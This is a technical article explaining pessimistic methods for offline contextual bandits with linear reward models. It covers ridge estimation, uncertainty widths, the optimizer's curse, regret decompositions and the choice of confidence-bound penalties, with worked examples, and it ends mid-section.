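# Pessimism in offline learning with linear reward models: how regret is bounded and what the bounds require

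## The problem: choosing actions from a fixed dataset

Offline learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner works out how to make decisions using only records of past ones. A hospital, for example, has files on which treatment each patient received and how the patient fared. A news site has logs of which article it showed each reader and whether the reader clicked. The learner has to turn such records into a rule for choosing treatments or articles for future patients or readers. Pessimism is a family of cautious methods that lower the estimated value of options about which the records contain little information. Much of the theory concerns linear reward models, in which the expected outcome is a weighted sum of known features.

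Why not simply collect more data? Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, give the plain answer that experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Nobody lets a half-trained program try out drugs on intensive-care patients to see what happens. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, point to medicine and autonomous driving, where health records and recordings of human drivers are plentiful but live trials are risky. (Chess and Go are the opposite case, since a simulator supplies as many games as anyone wants.)

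When a learner that can experiment overrates an action, it tries the action, gets poor results and lowers its estimate. An offline learner cannot correct its estimate this way before it has to commit to a choice.

### Contexts, actions and rewards

Researchers call the one-step version of the problem a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each action is an arm that pays out at an unknown average rate, and the context is what the player knows before pulling.

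In each round, a context $x$ arises (such as a patient's age and test results), someone takes an action $a$ (a treatment), and a reward $r$ follows, a number that measures how well things went. Rewards are noisy, so two patients with the same age and test results can respond differently to the same treatment. We write $r(x,a)$ for the average reward of action $a$ in context $x$. Unlike in multi-step problems, the action does not affect which context comes next.

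The dataset holds $N$ such rounds, $(x_1,a_1,r_1),\dots,(x_N,a_N,r_N)$. Each record shows the reward only for the action taken. The behaviour policy is the rule that produced the recorded actions, such as the habits of the hospital's doctors or last year's version of the website. The learner cannot control this policy and may not know it. Behaviour policies usually take some actions much more often than others. For example, doctors seldom prescribe a drug they have a low opinion of.

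The records are useful only if a given action in a given context has the same average reward in the data as it will have later. This fails when doctors acted on something they saw but did not record, for instance by giving the strongest drug to the patients who looked sickest. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses this harder case. Jin and colleagues assume it does not occur, and the analysis below relies on the same assumption.

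A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps each context to an action. Its value is the average reward it would earn on future contexts, which follow some distribution $\rho$:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[r(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

The regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is the value of a comparison policy minus the value of $\hat\pi$. The comparison policy is usually the best policy $\pi^*$, so regret is $V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)$. Some papers call regret "suboptimality" and a context a "state". The learner cannot compute regret because it depends on the true average rewards, but a theorem can give an upper bound that holds with high probability.

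### Fitting a linear reward model

With rich contexts, hardly any combination of context and action occurs twice. No two patients have the same file, so averaging the rewards of identical cases is hopeless and the learner needs a model that carries information from one case to another. The usual device is a feature map $\phi(x,a)$, a known function that turns a context and an action into a vector of $d$ numbers. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, assume that the average reward is exactly linear in these features:

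$$r(x,a)=\phi(x,a)^\top\theta^*,$$

where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of $d$ weights. Theorists call this assumption realizability. It is less restrictive than it looks, since a feature can itself be the square of the patient's age or the product of dose and body weight, but it is still an assumption. At one extreme each action gets a feature of its own, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. The model then shares nothing between actions and simply estimates one average for each.

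To estimate the weights, the learner can use ridge regression, which picks the vector $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_i-\phi(x_i,a_i)^\top\theta\big)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The sum measures how badly $\theta$ fits the recorded rewards. The extra term, with a positive constant $\lambda$ that the learner sets, pulls the weights towards zero. Without it the problem would have infinitely many solutions whenever the data leave some feature direction untouched. With it there is always exactly one:

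$$\hat\theta=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_i,a_i)\,r_i,\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_i,a_i)\phi(x_i,a_i)^\top .$$

The design matrix $\Lambda$ measures how much data lies in each feature direction. For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top\Lambda u$ equals $\lambda$ plus the sum of the squared components of the recorded features along $u$. When every action has its own feature, $\Lambda$ is diagonal, and each action's diagonal entry is $\lambda$ plus the number of times the action occurs in the data.

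From the design matrix comes the quantity on which pessimistic methods rest, the uncertainty width:

$$w(x,a)=\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x,a)} .$$

The width is small where the data determine the estimate well and large where they do not. With one feature per action, it reduces to $1/\sqrt{\lambda+N(a)}$, where $N(a)$ is the number of times action $a$ occurs in the dataset, so halving the width takes roughly four times the data. If the noise has variance one and $\lambda$ is negligible, the width is the standard error of the estimated reward. With a larger $\lambda$, the width is somewhat greater than the spread in the estimate that noise alone would cause.

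The width depends on the features of the recorded actions but not on their rewards, so a run of unusually high rewards leaves it unchanged. An action that nobody ever took can still have a small width if its features are a combination of features that the data cover well. The width does not indicate whether the linear model is correct.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

The greedy rule is the obvious way to use the fitted model. In each context, it takes the action with the highest estimated reward $\phi(x,a)^\top\hat\theta$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which this rule fails, with one context and two arms. The good arm has mean reward 1 and the poor arm 0, both with normal noise of variance 1. The dataset contains $N-1$ pulls of the good arm and one pull of the poor arm, so a greedy learner compares the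 good arm's average reward with a single reward from the poor arm.

The good arm's average has mean 1 and variance $1/(N-1)$. The poor arm's single reward has mean 0 and variance 1. The poor arm's figure minus the good arm's is therefore normal with mean $-1$ and variance $N/(N-1)$, and the learner errs whenever this difference comes out positive. The probability of that is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\tfrac{N-1}{N}}\right),$$

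where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. It is 0.24 for $N=2$, 0.17 for $N=10$, and then it levels off just below 0.16. Each mistake costs exactly 1, so the expected regret is the same number. Chen and colleagues prove only that it is at least 0.075, which is enough for their purpose: the regret does not go away as the dataset grows.

This result holds even though the behaviour policy took the best action every time but once. A learner that copied the most frequent action would choose correctly for every $N$ above 2. A million more pulls of the good arm would not help the greedy learner, because its mistake comes from the single observed reward for the poor arm, and those pulls leave that observation as noisy as before.

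The greedy rule can also fail when the noise is not normal. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case where the best arm always pays 1/2 and each of the other arms pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. An inferior arm that appears once in the data has a one-in-four chance of looking like the best arm. With ten such arms, each tried once, the chance that at least one looks best is $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%. They also prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 and any figure below 0.3, there is a problem in which each record has at least a 91% chance of coming from the best arm, yet the greedy rule's expected regret exceeds that figure.

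Ridge regression pulls estimates based on little data towards zero, which protects the learner only when zero is a low reward. In the two-armed example with $\lambda=1$, the poor arm's single reward counts for half, so for large $N$ it has to exceed 2 instead of 1 to cause an error, and the error probability drops to about 0.02. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which arm is better, but the means become 0 and $-1$. The poor arm's halved reward then beats the good arm's estimate whenever it is above zero, and the error probability returns to 0.16.

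Decision analysts knew of the underlying effect well before the recent work on offline learning. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The learner therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the best one, and its error on the best one averages zero because that estimate is unbiased.

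The effect can be large. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) works through Smith and Winkler's simplest case, where three options are all worth zero and their estimates are independent and normal with standard deviation one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and with ten options it averages 1.54. Real differences between the options weaken the effect, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three true values one standard deviation apart, their original article gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, which their 2007 correction raised to 0.54.

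Disappointment is the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value, whereas regret is the best option's true value minus the chosen option's true value. With three equally worthless options, the disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is zero. In offline data, the curse leads to regret because some options have fewer records than others. Their estimates are noisier and so more often extreme, which makes them more likely to be the maximum. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The learned policy and the estimation errors come from the same data, so the policy tends to choose actions whose values happen to be overestimated. If the policy were independent of the errors, unbiased errors would average out.

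The same effect has several names, including the winner's curse and post-decision surprise (*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, 2025). It also affects applied work. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two computed the gains from a fitted model's own predictions. The researchers then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities. By design, no assignment could beat a random one, but the standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Fitting separate models on separate halves of the data, one to choose and one to evaluate, did not reliably remove the problem, since misspecification and regularisation can bias both models. These results are evidence of inflated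 forecasts more than of bad choices, because a policy can improve outcomes and still fall short of its model's prediction.

*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that with finite data, only a deliberately pessimistic evaluation can reduce the optimism in the estimated maximum. The pessimistic rule subtracts a multiple of $w(x,a)$ from each estimate before comparing them. Whether this helps depends on the problem. In simulations in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), the greedy rule performed better on average across many problems drawn from a prior.

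### A three-action example

Linear models are special because rewards from one action change the estimate for another. The two-armed case leaves this out, but three actions in a single context are enough to show it. Their features are $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(0.6,0.8)$, all of length one. The behaviour policy took $A$ 99 times for a total reward of 50, took $B$ three times for a total of 2.4, and never took $C$. The learner sets $\lambda=1$.

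Since $A$ and $B$ lie along the two coordinate axes, the design matrix is diagonal, with entries $1+99$ and $1+3$:

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\theta=\left(\tfrac{50}{100},\tfrac{2.4}{4}\right)=(0.5,\,0.6).$$

The true parameter, which the learner does not know, is $\theta^*=(0.5,\,0.1)$.

| Action | Features | Times taken | Estimated reward | Width $w$ | True mean reward |
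|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

A greedy learner picks $C$, which has an estimated value of 0.78, and gets 0.38 on average. The disappointment is the gap between these two values, 0.40. The regret is 0.12, because $A$ was available and is worth 0.50.

The error starts with $B$. Its three recorded rewards average 0.8, although its true mean is 0.1. With noise of variance one, an average at least this high occurs about one time in nine. Ridge regression reduces the estimate to 0.6, which is still far too high, and the linear model uses it to estimate $C$'s reward as $0.6\times0.5+0.8\times0.6=0.78$. $B$'s records contribute 0.48 of this, whereas the true contribution is 0.08. The learner therefore chooses $C$, an action nobody has tried, because the recorded rewards for $B$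 happened to be high. The linear model is exactly right here, so the whole error is estimation error.

The squared width of $C$ is $0.36/100+0.64/4=0.1636$, and nearly all of it comes from the second coordinate, which only $B$'s records inform. $C$ still has a smaller width than $B$, even though the behaviour policy tried $B$ and never tried $C$, because $C$ draws partly on the well-covered first coordinate. Even unlimited data on $A$ would leave the width of $C$ at 0.40 and its estimate at 0.78.

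## Splitting the regret into its sources

In the three-action example, the greedy learner overestimated its chosen action by 0.40 but lost only 0.12 by choosing it. The size of an error doesn't determine how much regret it causes, and even a small error can change which action the learner chooses. To find out which errors matter, theorists write the regret as a sum of three terms and bound each one separately.

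### The one-step identity

Let the index $q(x,a)$ be the number that the learner compares across actions. For the greedy rule, the index is the estimated reward $\hat r(x,a)=\phi(x,a)^\top\hat\theta$. For the pessimistic rule, it is the estimated reward minus a penalty. Averaging the index over future contexts gives an estimated value for any policy:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[q(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

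Now take the regret $V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)$, and add and subtract both $\hat V(\pi^*)$ and $\hat V(\hat\pi)$. After regrouping,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimization error}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{spurious correlation}} .$$

This is plain algebra, so it holds for any index, any learned policy and any dataset. Li and colleagues use it in this form for linear contextual bandits. The labels come from Jin and colleagues, whose version also covers multi-step decisions.

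The first term is the amount by which the index is too low for the best policy. The middle term is the estimated value of the best policy minus that of $\hat\pi$, the policy the learner chose. It is never positive if the learner takes the action with the highest index in every context, because no policy can then have a higher estimated value than $\hat\pi$. The last term is the amount by which the index is too high for $\hat\pi$. For the greedy rule, this is the disappointment that Smith and Winkler studied.

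For the greedy choice of $C$ in the three-action example, where $A$ is the best action, the identity gives

$$0.12=(0.50-0.50)+(0.50-0.78)+(0.78-0.38)=0-0.28+0.40 .$$

The overestimate of $C$ had to exceed the true difference of 0.12 between $A$ and $C$ to change the choice. The remaining 0.28 made $C$ look better than $A$ but added no regret.

### Why the error at the learned policy is the dangerous one

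The first and last terms are both prediction errors. With unbiased estimates, the first term averages to zero over repeated datasets because the best policy does not depend on the dataset. The last term can have a large positive average because the learned policy is chosen using the dataset, which makes it subject to the optimizer's curse.

In the two-armed example from Chen and colleagues, with a very large dataset, the three terms of the greedy rule's regret average 0, $-0.08$ and 0.24, which add up to 0.16. All of the 0.24 comes from the 16% of datasets in which the learner picks the poor arm, where the overestimate averages about 1.5.

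The identity gives a simple bound for the greedy rule. The middle term is at most zero, and the other two are each at most the largest prediction error over the actions, so the regret in a given context is at most twice that error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from ratings and comparisons, sharpens this bound by taking the maximum only over a set of candidate actions that includes the best one and the chosen one. It also leaves out of the errors any shift that is common to all actions in a context. If every estimate for a patient is 0.3 too high, the first term falls by 0.3, the last term rises by 0.3, and the choice of treatment does not change.

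Even so, a single action with little data can make this bound large. A hospital might have excellent data on the best treatment and still get no useful guarantee because its files contain only three cases of another treatment that nobody recommends.

### The central inequality

A penalty removes this dependence on the other actions. Suppose that the learner has a penalty $\Gamma(x,a)$ at least as large as the prediction error everywhere:

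$$|\hat r(x,a)-r(x,a)|\le\Gamma(x,a)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }a .$$

The learner uses the index $q(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)-\Gamma(x,a)$ and takes the action with the highest index in each context. The gap between the true reward and the index is

$$r(x,a)-q(x,a)=\big[r(x,a)-\hat r(x,a)\big]+\Gamma(x,a).$$

By assumption, the bracket lies between $-\Gamma(x,a)$ and $\Gamma(x,a)$. Therefore

$$0\le r(x,a)-q(x,a)\le 2\,\Gamma(x,a).$$

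It remains to put this into the identity. The left-hand inequality means that the index is never above the true reward, so $\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le 0$ and the spurious correlation drops out. The optimization error is also at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ maximises the index. Only the first term is left, and the right-hand inequality limits it to twice the average penalty at the best policy:

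$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\Gamma(x,\pi^*(x))\big].$$

With $\Gamma(x,a)=\beta\,w(x,a)$, the right-hand side is $2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[w(x,\pi^*(x))]$. The uncertainty of actions that the best policy never takes does not appear in it.

The penalty counts twice because the estimate for the best action may be too low by as much as $\Gamma$, and the learner then subtracts another $\Gamma$ to get the action's index. The factor of two cannot be improved without further assumptions. For example, if the best action is worth 0.50, has a penalty of 0.10 and is estimated at 0.40, its index is 0.30. The learner will then choose a rival action whose reward is known to be exactly 0.31, and the regret is 0.19, just under the limit of 0.20.

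The proof applies the two halves of the condition to different policies. The estimate must not fall below the true value by more than the penalty at the best policy, or exceed it by more than the penalty at the learned policy. Since the learned policy isn't known in advance, the second requirement has to hold for every action it might take. The condition therefore covers all actions, even though the final bound involves only those of the best policy.

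Li and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that $\hat V(\pi)\le V(\pi)$ for each policy as a whole, so an overestimate in one context can offset an underestimate in another. The same steps then bound the regret by $V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)$. Whether the penalty applies to actions or to whole policies affects its form, as discussed later.

With noisy rewards, the condition on $\Gamma$ can hold only with some probability, say $1-\delta$, and the required size of $\beta$ depends on $\delta$. If all average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most 1, so for given recorded contexts and actions, the expected regret is at most the bound above plus $\delta$.

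### The three-action example with a penalty

With $\beta=1$, the learner subtracts one width from each estimate.

| Action | Estimated reward | Width | Index | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.404 | 0.376 | 0.38 |

The learner now picks $A$, the best action, and has no regret. The inequality bounds the regret by $2\times0.10=0.20$. The three terms are 0.10, 0 and $-0.10$. The estimate for $A$ was exactly right, so the first term comes entirely from the penalty, and the last term cancels it because the learner also chose $A$.

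The condition behind the inequality only just holds here. The estimate for $B$ is 0.50 too high and its width is 0.50, so any $\beta$ below 1 would violate the condition. The learner's choice is slightly less sensitive to $\beta$, since $A$ overtakes $C$ once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.92. The learner cannot check any of this because it does not have access to the true means. The next section covers how to set $\beta$ from quantities it does have.

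### Comparison with any policy

The proof never used the fact that $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It used only the fact that the learned policy has the highest index. The same steps therefore give, for every policy $\pi$,

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\Gamma(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

All of these inequalities hold at once because they rest on a single condition that does not depend on $\pi$. Comparing the learned policy with more policies therefore does not increase the probability of failure, and an analyst may even choose the comparison policy after looking at the data. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, state their results for an arbitrary comparison policy because the data may contain little information about the best one.

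To see what this adds, keep the same dataset but change the truth. Let the true parameter be $(0.5,\,0.7)$, so that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are worth 0.50, 0.70 and 0.86. The penalty with $\beta=1$ still exceeds every prediction error. The learner sees the same data as before and again picks $A$, but now it gives up 0.36 compared with $C$. The bound at $C$ is $2\times0.404$, or 0.81. Using $A$ as the comparison policy gives a better figure: $A$ is 0.36 worse than $C$, and the learned policy is at most 0.20 worse than $A$, so the regret is at most 0.56. In general, one can take whichever comparison policy gives the smallest total:

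$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\inf_{\pi}\Big(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)+2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\Gamma(x,\pi(x))\big]\Big).$$

The infimum, inf, is the smallest value over all policies, and the supremum, sup, is the largest. A somewhat worse policy with plenty of data can thus give a stronger guarantee than the best policy with little data. The greedy rule would have picked $C$ in this case and had no regret. The inequality bounds a pessimistic learner's regret, but it does not show that pessimism is better on every problem.

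### The decomposition of Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, start from a more general problem. Someone has to choose from a set of options but can see only a proxy for their true values, and picks the option with the highest proxy value. With policies as the options and $\hat V$ as the proxy, their theorem reads

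$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\inf_{\pi}\Big([V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)]+[V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)]\Big)+\sup_{\pi}\big(\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big).$$

To prove this, we again add and subtract terms, this time using an arbitrary policy $\pi$, and then bound the learned policy's overestimate by the largest overestimate of any policy.

The infimum is small if there is at least one good policy whose value the proxy does not greatly underestimate, but the supremum is small only if the proxy does not greatly overestimate the value of any policy. A method designed only for accurate prediction treats overestimates and underestimates alike, even though a single large overestimate can lead to choosing a bad policy and most underestimates do no harm.

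Any gap between the theorem's bound and the exact identity comes from the supremum. Inside the infimum, $V(\pi)$ cancels and leaves $V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi)$, which is smallest at the learned policy, so the infimum equals the sum of the identity's first two terms. For the greedy rule in the original three-action example, the bound is $-0.28+0.50=0.22$, while the true regret is 0.12. The bound is 0.10 higher because it uses the largest overestimate, which is 0.50 for $B$, instead of the 0.40 overestimate for the chosen action $C$.

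In some problems nothing is lost. Let one option be worth 0 and another 1, and let the proxy be 1 for both. If the tie goes to the worthless option, the regret is 1 and so is the bound. (Buckman and colleagues give this example but break the tie in favour of the good option, which would make the regret 0.)

They also study partial penalties. Suppose that the learner subtracts only $\alpha\Gamma$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The index can then be too low by at most $(1+\alpha)\Gamma$ and too high by at most $(1-\alpha)\Gamma$. Writing $U(\pi)$ for the average of $\Gamma(x,\pi(x))$ over future contexts, the theorem becomes

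$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\inf_{\pi}\Big(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)+(1+\alpha)U(\pi)\Big)+(1-\alpha)\sup_{\pi}U(\pi).$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives a bound for the greedy rule, and setting $\alpha=1$ removes the supremum and gives the central inequality. In the original example, the bound falls from 0.60 with no penalty to 0.40 with half the penalty and 0.20 with the full penalty. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) find the same contrast for a finite number of arms in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their greedy bound includes the uncertainty of worse arms, while their pessimistic bound is small if at least one good arm is well sampled.

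The bound is always lowest at $\alpha=1$, because raising $\alpha$ adds $U(\pi)$ for the comparison policy and subtracts the largest $U$ of any policy, which is at least as big. Buckman and colleagues remark that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between 0 and 1, which makes sense only for the actual regret. The actual regret can be lower with a smaller penalty, as it was when $C$ was the best action.

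Their experiments tested whether data from a very good policy can hurt a greedy learner in larger problems, as it did with two arms. They varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal or near-optimal in a small grid world with 2,000 recorded steps and in four simplified Atari games with 500,000. The greedy method did well on exploratory data and poorly on data from the best behaviour policies. Pessimistic methods generally worked on both kinds of data. The exception was the game Freeway, where the greedy method came close to the optimum on some mixed datasets while the pessimistic one barely improved on copying the behaviour policy.

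### Approximation error and estimation error

So far, the prediction error has been a single quantity. It has two sources, and more data reduce only one of them. Let $\bar\theta$ be the parameter of the best linear approximation to the true average rewards. Then

$$r(x,a)-\hat r(x,a)=\underbrace{r(x,a)-\phi(x,a)^\top\bar\theta}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\phi(x,a)^\top(\bar\theta-\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

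The approximation error is zero if the reward is linear in the features, as in the three-action example. The estimation error comes from noise and from ridge regression, which shrinks the estimates towards zero. For action $B$, noise raised the estimate by 0.525 and shrinkage lowered it by 0.025, for a net overestimate of 0.50.

The "best" linear model can be defined in several ways. Lee and colleagues choose $\bar\theta$ to minimise the squared error against the true average rewards at the recorded contexts and actions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), which deals with learners that can experiment, instead defines the error pointwise, for individual contexts and actions. Changing $\bar\theta$ shifts error between the two terms but leaves their total unchanged. Both papers use the true reward to define the best policy.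 If they used the best linear model instead, a learner could match the benchmark and still be far from the best achievable value.

The width $w(x,a)$ relates only to the estimation error. Suppose, then, that $\beta w(x,a)$ is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, and write $m(x,a)$ for the approximation error. The central inequality applies to the linear function $\phi(x,a)^\top\bar\theta$ in place of the true reward. Going back to the true reward adds $m$ at the comparison policy and subtracts it at the learned policy. Taking absolute values gives the bound that Lee and colleagues prove:

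$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}|m(x,\pi(x))|+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}|m(x,\hat\pi(x))|+2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[w(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

The right-hand side again depends on the learned policy, because the penalty removed that policy's estimation error but not its approximation error. The learner may well choose actions for which the linear model is badly wrong.

For instance, suppose the three actions have the same features as before, but $A$ and $B$ are both worth 0.50 and $C$ only 0.20. With unlimited data on $A$ and $B$, the learner finds $\bar\theta=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and predicts $0.6\times0.5+0.8\times0.5=0.70$ for $C$. All the widths shrink to zero, including $C$'s, because its features are a linear combination of those of $A$ and $B$. The pessimistic learner takes $C$ and has a regret of 0.30. The linear model fits the mean rewards of $A$ and $B$ perfectly, so no check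 against the recorded data would reveal the problem. The section on nonlinear rewards discusses how large the approximation terms can become and what a learner can do about them.

Some papers use the term "approximation error" for a loss that has nothing to do with the reward model. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, consider learners that choose from a restricted class of policies $\Pi$. Their approximation error is

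$$V(\pi^*)-\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi),$$

the value lost because the class may not contain the best policy. If a hospital insists on one drug for all its patients, this loss can be large even when the reward is exactly linear. Conversely, the learner in the last example was free to choose $A$, so its policy class cost nothing, while its reward model was off by 0.50 at $C$. With a restricted class, the central inequality still holds for every comparison policy in $\Pi$, as long as the learned policy has the highest $\hat V$ in the class. The full regret then also includes the loss from the restriction.

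Brandfonbrener and colleagues also use "estimation error" differently, to mean the value lost by a learner that sees the rewards of all actions in each recorded context but has only finitely many records. They add a third part, the bandit error, which is the further loss from seeing only the reward of the action taken. The bandit error can be negative. If the behaviour policy is nearly optimal and the rewards are very noisy, the recorded actions may be a better guide than the rewards, and a learner that overfits to those actions can outperform one that sees every reward.

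## Setting the size of the penalty

The central inequality requires $\beta\,w(x,a)$ to be at least as large as the prediction error for every context and action. The learner can compute the width $w(x,a)$ from the log, but the penalty scale $\beta$ has to come from assumptions about the noise and the parameter. Suppose from here on that the reward is exactly linear in the features, so that the whole error is estimation error. (When it isn't, the penalty needs extra width, as a later section discusses.)

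### Bounding the estimation error

Write $\phi_i$ for the features of record $i$ and $\eta_i=r_i-\phi_i^\top\theta^*$ for its noise. Substituting $r_i=\phi_i^\top\theta^*+\eta_i$ into the ridge formula gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*=\underbrace{\Lambda^{-1}z}_{\text{noise}}-\underbrace{\lambda\Lambda^{-1}\theta^*}_{\text{shrinkage}},\qquad z=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i\,\eta_i .$$

The vector $z$ is the sum, over all records, of the noise times the feature vector. The shrinkage term is the bias from ridge regression.

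To get the error for one action, multiply by $\phi(x,a)^\top$ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The useful length here is $\|v\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^\top\Lambda^{-1}v}$, because the length of $\phi(x,a)$ in this sense is exactly the width. Since no eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ is below $\lambda$, the shrinkage part simplifies too, and

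$$\big|\phi(x,a)^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big|\le w(x,a)\Big(\|z\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,\|\theta^*\|\Big).$$

The bracket is the same for every context and action, so any number at least that large is a valid $\beta$. The learner knows neither $\theta^*$ nor $z$. For the first it has to assume an upper bound $S$ on $\|\theta^*\|$. For the second, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, supply what theorists call a self-normalised bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

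$$\|z\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\le R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(\Lambda)^{1/2}}{\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}\,\delta}},$$

and therefore a valid choice is

$$\beta=R\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\delta}+\log\frac{\det\Lambda}{\det(\lambda I)}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability the analyst accepts, and $R$ measures the size of the noise. The noise is assumed to be $R$-sub-Gaussian, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[e^{u\eta}]\le e^{u^2R^2/2}$ for every number $u$, given everything that happened before the reward arrived. This holds for zero-mean noise that is either normal with standard deviation $R$ or confined to an interval of length $2R$. For clicks, which are 0 or 1, $R$ can be 1/2. The ratio of determinants is the product of the factors by which the data have enlarged the design matrix in each of $d$ directions. "Self-normalised" means that the matrix used to measure $z$ comes from the same records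 as $z$.

The proof is short. Take $R=1$ and let $G=\Lambda-\lambda I$. For any fixed vector $u$, the sub-Gaussian condition implies that $\exp(u^\top z-\tfrac12u^\top Gu)$ has expectation at most 1. The worst direction $u$ depends on the noise, so the proof averages over all directions instead, drawing $u$ from a normal distribution with covariance $I/\lambda$. The average works out to

$$\left(\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det\Lambda}\right)^{1/2}\exp\!\big(\tfrac12\|z\|^2_{\Lambda^{-1}}\big),$$

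and its expectation is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with expectation at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

The parameters $\theta$ with $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Lambda(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta^2$ form a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrower in directions with more records. The pessimistic index $\phi^\top\hat\theta-\beta w$ is the action's lowest reward under any parameter in the ellipsoid.

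If no feature vector is longer than $L$, the determinant is at most $(\lambda+NL^2/d)^d$. The noise part of $\beta$ therefore grows at most like $\sqrt{d\log N}$, which increases much faster with the dimension $d$ than with the sample size $N$.

### The gap between the guarantee and the choice

In the three-action example, let the noise have $R=1$ and assume that $\|\theta^*\|\le1$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the determinant of $\Lambda$ is $100\times4=400$, and

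$$\beta=\sqrt{2\log\frac{\sqrt{400}}{0.05}}+1=3.46+1=4.46 .$$

The width of $A$ is 0.10, so the central inequality guarantees a regret of at most $2\times4.46\times0.10=0.89$ against $A$. This bound is weak, because features and parameter have length at most 1, so every mean reward lies between $-1$ and 1 and the regret cannot exceed 2. Yet the learner already picks $A$ for any $\beta$ above about 0.92.

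Part of the slack comes from this dataset. The noise vector was $z=(0.5,\,2.1)$, with $\|z\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=1.05$, where the formula allows 3.46. The shrinkage term was 0.07, where the formula allows 1. The formula allows more because it has to cover 95% of datasets and every parameter of length at most 1. It also bounds the error in all directions at once, while the choice between $A$ and $C$ depends on the error in a single direction, the difference between their features.

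The table shows how often, over many datasets, the learner fails to pick the best action for different values of $\beta$, under each of the two true parameters used earlier. The counts stay at 99, 3 and 0, and each dataset has newly drawn normal noise.

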